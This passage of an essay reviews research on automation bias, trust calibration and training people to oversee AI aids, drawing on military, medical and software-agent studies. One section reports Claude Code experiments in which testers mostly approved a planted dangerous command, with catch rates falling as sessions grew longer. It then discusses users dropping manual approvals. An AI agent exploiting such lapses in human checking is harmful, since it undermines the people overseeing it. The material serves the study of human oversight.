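| Modelled rate of following, wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often each group did so, because they count every trial, including those in which the AI was right. About half of the advice was wrong. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of their 516 trials gives 7.8%, and dividing the civilians' 143 errors by half of their 1,592 trials gives 18.0%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and views of AI, estimates the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

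The 8.3% counts only cadets who gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so it doesn't mean that the cadets caught nearly 92% of the errors. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft from the start, and then saw the AI give the same wrong answer, also let the error through. If cadets gave a correct first answer in 77% of cases, as in practice, and then abandoned it in 8% of all cases, their catch rate would be about 69%. The same calculation gives the civilians about 34%. Both figures are probably off by several points, since the timed trials differed from the practice ones, but they show how much the catch rate depends on being able to do the task without the aid.

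The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues use the term for trials in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. They write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they seem not to have done so. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 they analysed. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer only half the time, so selecting only contradictions should have left about 260.

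The 44.4% therefore seems to include many cadets who were right, saw the AI agree and had nothing to change. If 77% of first answers were correct, these would make up around 200 of the 229 cases. For the civilians, the figure would be around 410 of 718. The two groups could then have behaved quite differently despite their nearly identical rates, with the cadets accepting a good correction more readily. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the cadets resisted wrong advice by resisting all advice, but it cannot show how averse either group was to advice.

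### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but concede that they cannot prove it. The practice scores offer a simpler explanation. A practice score of 52% on a choice between two answers is barely better than chance. A civilian who could not tell the aircraft apart had no reason to prefer a guess to the advice of an algorithm, especially one described as extensively tested, so changing an answer was hardly a failure to weigh the evidence.

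The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice trials measure skill poorly. If every civilian had the same true accuracy of 52%, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the actual standard deviation was 0.25. The differences in practice scores were therefore mostly luck, and some of the remaining gap between the groups may reflect skill at telling aircraft apart.

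The cadets scored about twice as high on a short AI quiz, and more of them doubted that AI is generally more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those emailed), and more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to reply.

The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become a familiar part of student life. The experiment depends on what people imagine when a message mentions "an AI algorithm". Three years of using chatbots and catching their mistakes could have changed this even if, as Kahn and colleagues argue, the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. A new civilian sample from 2025 would settle the question with little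 effort, since the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was unfinished (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. A good trainer would want operators to consider a system's test record, but the advice in this experiment was wrong half the time under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the better label. Operators in the field likewise depend on the description of their aid being true.

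Two features of the experiment's design limit how well its results apply to Maven. The cadets gave an answer before seeing the advice, which should weaken anchoring, whereas a Maven user sees the box and the target together. The experiment also did not test omission errors. Cadets could not revise their answers when no advice came, so the results could not show whether they had relied on the AI to alert them.

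### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier experiment was much larger, and its result bears directly on short courses. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored each on an index of AI background, which combined a quiz, experience with programming and AI products, and how much the person had heard or read about AI. The researchers predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between.

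The results partly fit. After AI advice, people with the lowest background scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, the rate rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

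The rise has better support than the fall. Their model contains these two terms, where x is the background score and the result feeds into the log-odds of changing an answer:

1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression peaks at x ≈ 0.42 and falls to the reported 16% only at x = 1, a score nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, it gives about 19%, close to its starting value. Few people scored near the top of the range, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The raw averages, without the model's adjustments, peak earlier, near the average respondent's score. So the data do not establish how much someone has to know before their reliance starts to fall.

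These percentages also count people who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one together with people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so a higher rate means more reliance but not necessarily more error. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who follow AI news may differ from others in ways that also affect how they take advice.

Even so, the result is worrying because a brief introduction to AI may make operators less careful, by giving them enough familiarity to feel comfortable with the system but not enough to know where it fails. The cadets' average background score, 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, would place them near the peak of the fitted curve, yet they deferred less than civilians did. Something other than general AI knowledge probably protected them. In the large sample, people who had done better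 during practice relied on the AI a little less, which also suggests that skill at the task is protective.

### Physicians after 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, two and a half times the length of the Army's Maven course. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, and it addressed the models' mistakes directly.

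In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use their usual references and, if they chose, consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and deliberately inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

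The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists points in the main score for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or contradict each one, the best single diagnosis and sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

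These averages probably understate the effect of a bad recommendation. The registered plan was to compare all six cases, and for three of them both groups received the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones:

2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7

The calculation for the top diagnosis happens to give the same figure. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not have followed its errors, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. Still, with a score of 62%, many of these physicians reached sound diagnoses despite bad advice. We cannot tell from the score whether they noticed the error or never read the advice.

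The trial shows that physicians can still follow bad advice after 20 hours of AI training, even when using the advice is optional. It does not show that the training was useless, because Qazi and colleagues did not give the same flawed advice to physicians without the course. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Researchers have since tested behavioural nudges, which involve interface design as much as knowledge, on 72 physicians with similar training.

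### Whether people can feel the difference

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gathered evidence on whether operators sense when an aid is misleading them. They studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked through a case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

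Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The average rose, and the weakest students gained most, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway. The exercise was a success for most purposes, but the average does not show that more than a quarter of the 91 students whose accuracy changed ended up further from the right answer.

Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had influenced them, but their ratings did not show whether it had made them more or less accurate. A student who treated a strong sense of influence as a warning would have discarded more good changes than bad ones. Hayden and colleagues used a single case and had no group that reranked without AI, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other cases. The result still gives trainers a reason not to rely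 on trainees' own reports of how well they handled the aid.

### Whether experience protects

If skill at the task matters so much, experts should catch more errors than beginners. An earlier result from 2023 remains the clearest test. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*

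| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The least and most experienced radiologists were less than three points apart when the suggestions were correct, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. A hospital that tested only correct suggestions would have missed almost all of the experts' advantage.

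Yet even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and those with moderate experience did only five points better than those with almost none. We should not read these figures as catch rates for a real product, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and rarer errors could be harder to catch. The researchers may also have put the wrong suggestions on cases where two ratings were both defensible. Both columns describe readings made with suggestions, so the difference between them combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

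More recent work has found a similar pattern with smaller losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants interpreted X-rays without help before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Comparing their accuracy before and after shows how much the AI helped or harmed them. When the AI was right, accuracy rose about as much among students (13.0 points) as among all participants (13.4 points). When it was wrong, accuracy fell twice as much among students (9.6 points) as among all participants (4.8 points).

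On those figures, students gain 13.0 points when the aid is right and lose 9.6 when it is wrong, so they would benefit on average from any aid that was right more than about 42% of the time. A school or hospital would therefore see its students' average results improve with almost any usable aid, and their greater tendency to be misled by wrong recommendations would barely affect that average.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, found an even larger advantage for training. It compared 20 radiology residents at two stages of training, and the odds of automation bias among the seniors were about a tenth of those among the juniors (an odds ratio of 0.09). If a junior followed wrong advice half the time, a senior with that advantage would follow it about 8% of the time. The true advantage could be much smaller, because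 the study had only 20 residents. They also read written descriptions instead of images, so the study didn't test their ability to spot a tumour.

How residents use an aid may matter as well as how much they know. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports radiology residents' reasons for revising a reading after they saw AI output. When they changed the rating, they gave a mixture of reasons, and some said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Changing the rating sends the resident back to the image, whereas changing only confidence makes the resident surer without new evidence, and would do so even if both the resident and the AI were wrong.

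An eight-hour course can teach a soldier to use Maven, and perhaps to remember that it makes mistakes, but it cannot replace the years of studying aerial images of vehicles that let an analyst see at once that the wheels are wrong.

### Explanations from the model

In another experiment from 2023, biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and showing them the reasons behind the predictions did not significantly reduce the damage. Developers often hope that such explanations will make up for missing expertise. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, and deliberately biased some of the AI predictions, for example by tying a diagnosis to the patient's age. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had driven the prediction. In the biased cases, these parts were often irrelevant to the disease, which should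 have made the clinicians suspicious.

Language models can offer much fuller explanations, but these have not clearly worked better. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a model's answer and a third time after reading its written reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not help. The odds ratio for this effect was about 46, but its confidence interval ran from about 6 to nearly 6,000, so the study supports the direction of the effect but provides almost no information about its size.

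An explanation gives the operator something else to check, and checking it takes the same knowledge as checking the recommendation. Suppose Maven highlighted the shape under the tarpaulin as its reason for "launcher". An imagery analyst might see that the shape is too short for a rocket tube and reject the target faster than without the highlight. A recruit who has never seen a launcher from above would learn only that the label came with a reason, and might accept the label with more confidence.

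## How trust forms in the first days of use

A recruit who can't judge the label or the reason given for it still has to accept or reject the target. The recruit can base that decision only on a general opinion of the system, formed in the few hours since the course began.

### Trust in place of understanding

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of how trust works, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help us reach a goal when we are unsure of the outcome and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator may also rely on an aid they distrust because they have no time to check it.

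A simple tool requires little trust because its user can see how it works. Operators can't fully understand a complex system, so they rely on trust instead, and they can trust it too much or too little. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

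Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The soldier may know that the aid labelled the practice vehicles correctly, that it identifies vehicles by their outline from above, and that its developers intended it for desert footage. A soldier who knows only the first fact has no reason to expect trouble in the snow. Knowing the other two would give some warning before the first error.

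Early trust depends mostly on how well the system performs. In one field study that Lee and See describe, workers adapting to new technology began with trial and error, then came to understand how the technology worked, and ended with something like faith. An eight-hour course probably takes most soldiers no further than trial and error. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile, so it may collapse at the first bad surprise.

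### Calibrated on average

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match a system's abilities. Calibration is the overall match. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and it is poor when a large change in ability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or situation. An operator with high functional specificity might trust Maven to find vehicles but not to choose weapons. One with high temporal specificity trusts it less when the weather worsens.

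An operator can have good calibration and still lack the rest. Suppose that the aid is right 98% of the time in the desert and 70% in snow, and that one case in ten is in snow:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95

A soldier who believes that the aid is right 95% of the time is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but slightly too wary in the desert and 25 percentage points too trusting in the snow. In every 100 cases, the aid makes about three errors in the 10 snow cases and 1.8 in the 90 desert cases, so more than 60% of its errors occur where the soldier trusts it far too much.

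More practice of the same kind won't fix this, because it only makes the soldier's estimate of the aid's average performance more precise. The soldier has to connect the snow with the aid's weakness, but the box on the screen looks the same in both places.

### What the first cases teach

Instructors have good reason to start with easy cases that the aid gets right, because beginners are still learning the screens and a wrong recommendation would confuse them. But the beginners are also forming an opinion of the aid from weak evidence. After 20 correct recommendations in a row, an error rate as high as 14% is still plausible, since an aid that bad would produce such a run one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate above 1% by the same standard takes about 300 correct recommendations in a row. Even 300 correct recommendations in the desert would be almost no evidence of how well the aid works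 in snow.

The rise in operators' trust during DASH 3 fits this pattern. Henley reports that scepticism was common at the start. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, the operator who spoke of "80% solutions", had doubted that software could help with such difficult and nuanced planning. She changed her mind after finding that the tools were easy to use and saved time, and said that even these incomplete plans increased her trust.

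Some of that increase was justified, since the best tool produced viable plans about twice as often as people did. But a tool is just as easy to use, and saves just as much time, when its plan doesn't account for clouds. The operators also learned in favourable conditions, with little bad weather and no observed hallucinations.

Imperfect output made Nguyen trust the tools more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a study of forecasting, offers a likely reason: people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify what it produces. An operator who fills a visible gap in a plan feels in control of it, but this prepares them poorly for a plan that looks finished and contains a hidden fault.

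Later experience can correct operators' first impression of an aid only if they learn of its errors. Take operators A and B from the earlier comparison, now with an aid that is 90% accurate, and suppose that nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. If they count every recommendation they accept as correct, the only errors they know of are the recommendations they rejected. A rejects about 2% of recommendations and concludes that the aid is right 98% of the time. B, who checks more, rejects 9.5% and estimates its accuracy at 90.5%, which is close to the truth. The operator who checks less therefore sees a better record and has less reason to check more.

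### After a visible error

When errors are obvious, trust can fall too far. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted the class percentile real business school applicants had reached. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of the model's, both or neither, with the true result after each one. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Afterwards they rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

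| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People's confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its forecasts, but their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own, which were worse. Those who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model, although across the five studies 83% of them had seen it beat the human forecaster. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

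In that study, the model was only modestly more accurate than the participants, missing by an average of 23 percentiles compared with their 27. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore asked people to rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. Those who had seen the model's forecasts still chose it less often than those who had not. Among people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts, this effect was not statistically significant at first, but it was when the study was repeated with 1,036 participants.

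This result may not contradict the experiments in which people followed bad advice too readily, because the situations differ. Here participants saw the true answer after every forecast, and since numerical forecasts are nearly always off by some amount, they repeatedly saw the model err. They also had to accept or refuse the model for all ten applicants at once. A soldier decides on each target separately and may never learn what an approved target was.

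The same operator could therefore make both mistakes. If the soldier sees the aid label a school bus "launcher", they may then reject more of its labels everywhere, including correct ones in clear desert, without getting any better at recognising the plywood decoy. In signal detection terms, the error would shift the soldier's criterion without changing their sensitivity.

### Early errors and late ones

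Even a perfectly reasonable operator would react more strongly to an early error than to a later one. One mistake in the first five cases suggests an accuracy of 80%, while one in the first hundred suggests 99%. But if two such operators each see one mistake in a hundred cases, they should end up with the same opinion of the system, regardless of when the mistake came. Any difference in opinion that remains because of the timing is an order effect. To measure it, a trainer could show two groups the same cases, with the errors at the beginning for one group and at the end for the other, and then give both the same test.

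*The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, described research on the psychology of trust calibration as scarce. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and still found that researchers had neglected how reliance develops over time. But they list a poor first impression among the factors that made reliance less appropriate, which fits the results of Dietvorst and colleagues.

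Late errors carry a different risk, which a large recent experiment measured. Claude Code, a software agent made by the AI company Anthropic, carries out programming tasks by running commands, and can ask the user's permission for each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

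Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A tester who had approved 50 harmless commands had good evidence that the next would be harmless too, and may have stopped reading.

Boredom and fatigue would produce the same decline, and the experiment can't separate them from trust. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Giving some testers a break before the dangerous command and randomizing when the command appears would help separate these explanations. Whichever explanation is right, trainers can't assume that an operator who catches an error in the first ten minutes will still catch it in the second hour.

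### Measuring reliance instead of trust

Catch rates and false rejection rates leave one thing out, which is what the operator would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that someone who accepts correct advice may have recognised that it was good, or may simply have had the same answer already. They therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, and count only the cases in which the two disagree. This gives two measures:

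relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the aid's right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the aid was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer / times the person was right at first and the aid was wrong

Suppose two operators, X and Y, each label 100 vehicles as "launcher" or "truck". Each is right 70 times at first, the aid is right 80 times, and their errors are independent. When an operator and the aid agree, the operator keeps the answer.

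| First answer | Aid | Cases | X ends up right | Y ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Operators X and Y both finish with 81% accuracy, slightly better than the aid alone, but they rely on it differently. When X is wrong at first and the aid is right, X switches to the aid's answer 75% of the time (relative AI reliance). When X is right at first and the aid is wrong, X keeps the right answer 50% of the time (relative self-reliance). Y's rates are 50% and 93%. X needs to learn to keep a right answer when the aid disagrees, while Y needs to learn to accept the aid's corrections. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often conflate how people rely on an aid with how good their decisions are, as anyone who saw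 only these operators' accuracy would.

Unlike the two newer measures, the catch rate counts the six cases in which operator and aid were wrong together, so it is lower than relative self-reliance. X's catch rate is 35% (7 of the aid's 20 errors) and Y's is 65% (13 of 20). An organisation still needs the catch rate to know how many errors get through, while the two newer measures help it decide what to teach.

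An intervention can push the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, meaning people accepted more good corrections. But compared with no explanation, they lowered relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25%, as people gave up more right answers.

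A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people were no better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who resemble the recruit more than the imagery analyst. The measures also require people to give their own answer before seeing the system's, which Maven users don't do. Instructors could still ask trainees to do so, but this might make them more careful than they would be at work.

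### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Asking operators how far they trust the aid is much easier than observing their behaviour, but their answers only partly reflect how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on the AI and how often they followed it, so stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in following advice. How often people follow advice also does not show whether they follow it when it is right. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, so a low score may come from someone who is checking properly.

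Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This is one surprising result, but an air force that used such a scale to screen out trusting operators might lose some of its best monitors.

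A general question about trust produces a general answer. The soldier who rates the aid at 95% has answered accurately, but nobody could tell from that rating what the soldier will do in the snow. A questionnaire is still useful for predicting whether people will use a new tool at all.

### When experienced users stop approving

Software agents provide a rare record of how checking changes over months of real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

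Anthropic argues that these users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. In the terms used earlier, they have replaced a gate with a switch. There is a good case for this, because most of the time spent reading commands goes to harmless ones, as it does with checking targets. The same attention might catch more if users directed it at the agent's overall plan. They seem to sense this, since they approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Some of those rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than a fault in the plan.

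*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise describes overseeing agents as a mix of auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Mistakes in software are also often repairable. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence of good monitoring than they first appear. New users who approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt in each turn, and the rate per minute might not have risen at all. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. People who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more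 trusting from the start.

The 97% approval rate is also ambiguous. Anthropic reads it as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a careful user would approve just as many commands if nearly all of them were safe. The testers' responses to the planted command are more informative. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users refuse 3% of all commands, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, and about 0.2 after 50 requests, compared with 2.1 for the operator in the first example. These figures are rough because they combine two groups of people, and Anthropic published the data to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Still, a 5% catch rate for a clearly dangerous command is so low that experienced users who turn off approvals may be giving up very little.

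Anthropic could test whether experienced users gain anything by letting the agent run and watching it. It could show each of them the same dangerous command and count how many stop it in time. Even a good result would apply only where there is time to stop. A programmer can interrupt a long task halfway through and undo most of it, but a soldier who approves a strike on a truck has no later chance to intervene.

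## Rare failures and frequent alarms

A soldier who has only one chance to stop a strike must be alert when it comes, which may be after weeks of sound advice from a good aid. Operators of other systems get hundreds of warnings a day, only a few of which matter, and this wears them down. A short course reproduces neither condition, because instructors need to show many errors to teach what an error looks like, and the warnings they choose as examples usually matter.

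### Long runs without a failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people are worse at noticing automation's failures when its reliability stays constant. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the system detected stayed high or stayed low throughout, while for the others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

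After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, compared with about four in five among people whose system's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so a predictable record may be enough to make people check less carefully, even when the record is bad.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Short courses tend to teach the aid by itself, so a trainee who studies the screen for 15 minutes with nothing else to do is working in the conditions in which people monitor best. To expose lapses in monitoring, an exercise would have to run well past 20 minutes and give the trainee other work.

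Those participants saw the automation fail many times, but few operators of a good aid will. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a harder test in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People who also had to fly the simulator were less likely to notice the failure near the end of the session than near the start. The design is realistic, but it shows only whether each person noticed one failure. An organisation could use it to estimate how a group of graduates performs, but not to certify any one of them.

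### Why people miss rare things

Fading attention is only part of the explanation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, with no time limit. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

According to a leading account of this low-prevalence effect, a searcher decides both how long to keep looking and how much evidence to require before reporting a target. Someone who expects to find nothing gives up sooner and requires more evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect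 on sensitivity (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

Part of this shift is reasonable. Let p be the share of an aid's recommendations that are wrong, and suppose that the operator wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting all mistakes equally. In the bell-curve model of the operator, the best threshold for rejecting a recommendation lies this many standard deviations above the average for correct ones:

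threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The logarithm is zero when half the recommendations are wrong and grows as errors become rarer. The table gives the results for the operator from the first example, whose d′ is about 2.1.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 51% | 2% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.06% |

A trainee who caught 86% of the errors in a course with many errors could therefore catch only 14% at work and still make as few mistakes overall as possible. But if a missed error did 99 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the best threshold when 1% of cases contain errors would be the same as in the top row. The operator would have to keep to that threshold even though nearly every case they saw was free of errors.

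Experts show the same effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into routine screening at an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

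False alarms were also rarer in the clinic (20% versus 27% in the laboratory), but the difference was not statistically significant. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. A change of criterion large enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would, by itself, have raised misses only from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase in misses may reflect shorter searches or other differences between a clinic and an experiment. It could also be chance, since the clinic's miss rate comes from 50 cancers, each read once.

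Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation further when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. An instructor who builds a realistic exercise with few errors, and then confirms every answer, may teach trainees to stop expecting errors. Operators at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction and begin to count borderline cases as targets.

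Another reason the average shift is probably too high is that smaller studies reported larger effects. The experiments also used targets in images, and the effect may be somewhat different for an aid's mistakes. But the meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but it does not clearly protect people from the effect of rarity.

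People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that appear least often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a mobile game that simulates airport baggage screening, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In an extreme case described by Wolfe (2016) in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla.

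A soldier who corrects several mislabelled trucks a day may stay alert to that mistake and still miss the first plywood launcher in a year. Inserting known targets into the work helps, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it mainly helps people find targets of the same kind as those inserted.

### How many alerts are true

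If people miss rare problems, an obvious answer is to have software warn them. But rarity also determines how many of the warnings are worth reading. The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, p, is now the share of cases with a real problem. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert (a different use of the word from d′), and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that do not. Then:

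share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When a problem affects 1% of cases, an alert with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is correct about 15% of the times it triggers. Among 10,000 cases, 100 have the problem, and 90 of those trigger the alert. Of the 9,900 cases without the problem, 495 (5%) also trigger it. The operator therefore sees 585 alerts, of which 90 are true.

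Even perfect sensitivity would hardly change this, since only 17% of the alerts would be true. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false alerts to 99 and bring the true share to 48%. In a classroom where half of the practice cases have the problem, 95% of the original software's alerts would be true. Graduates then find that most of its alerts at work are false.

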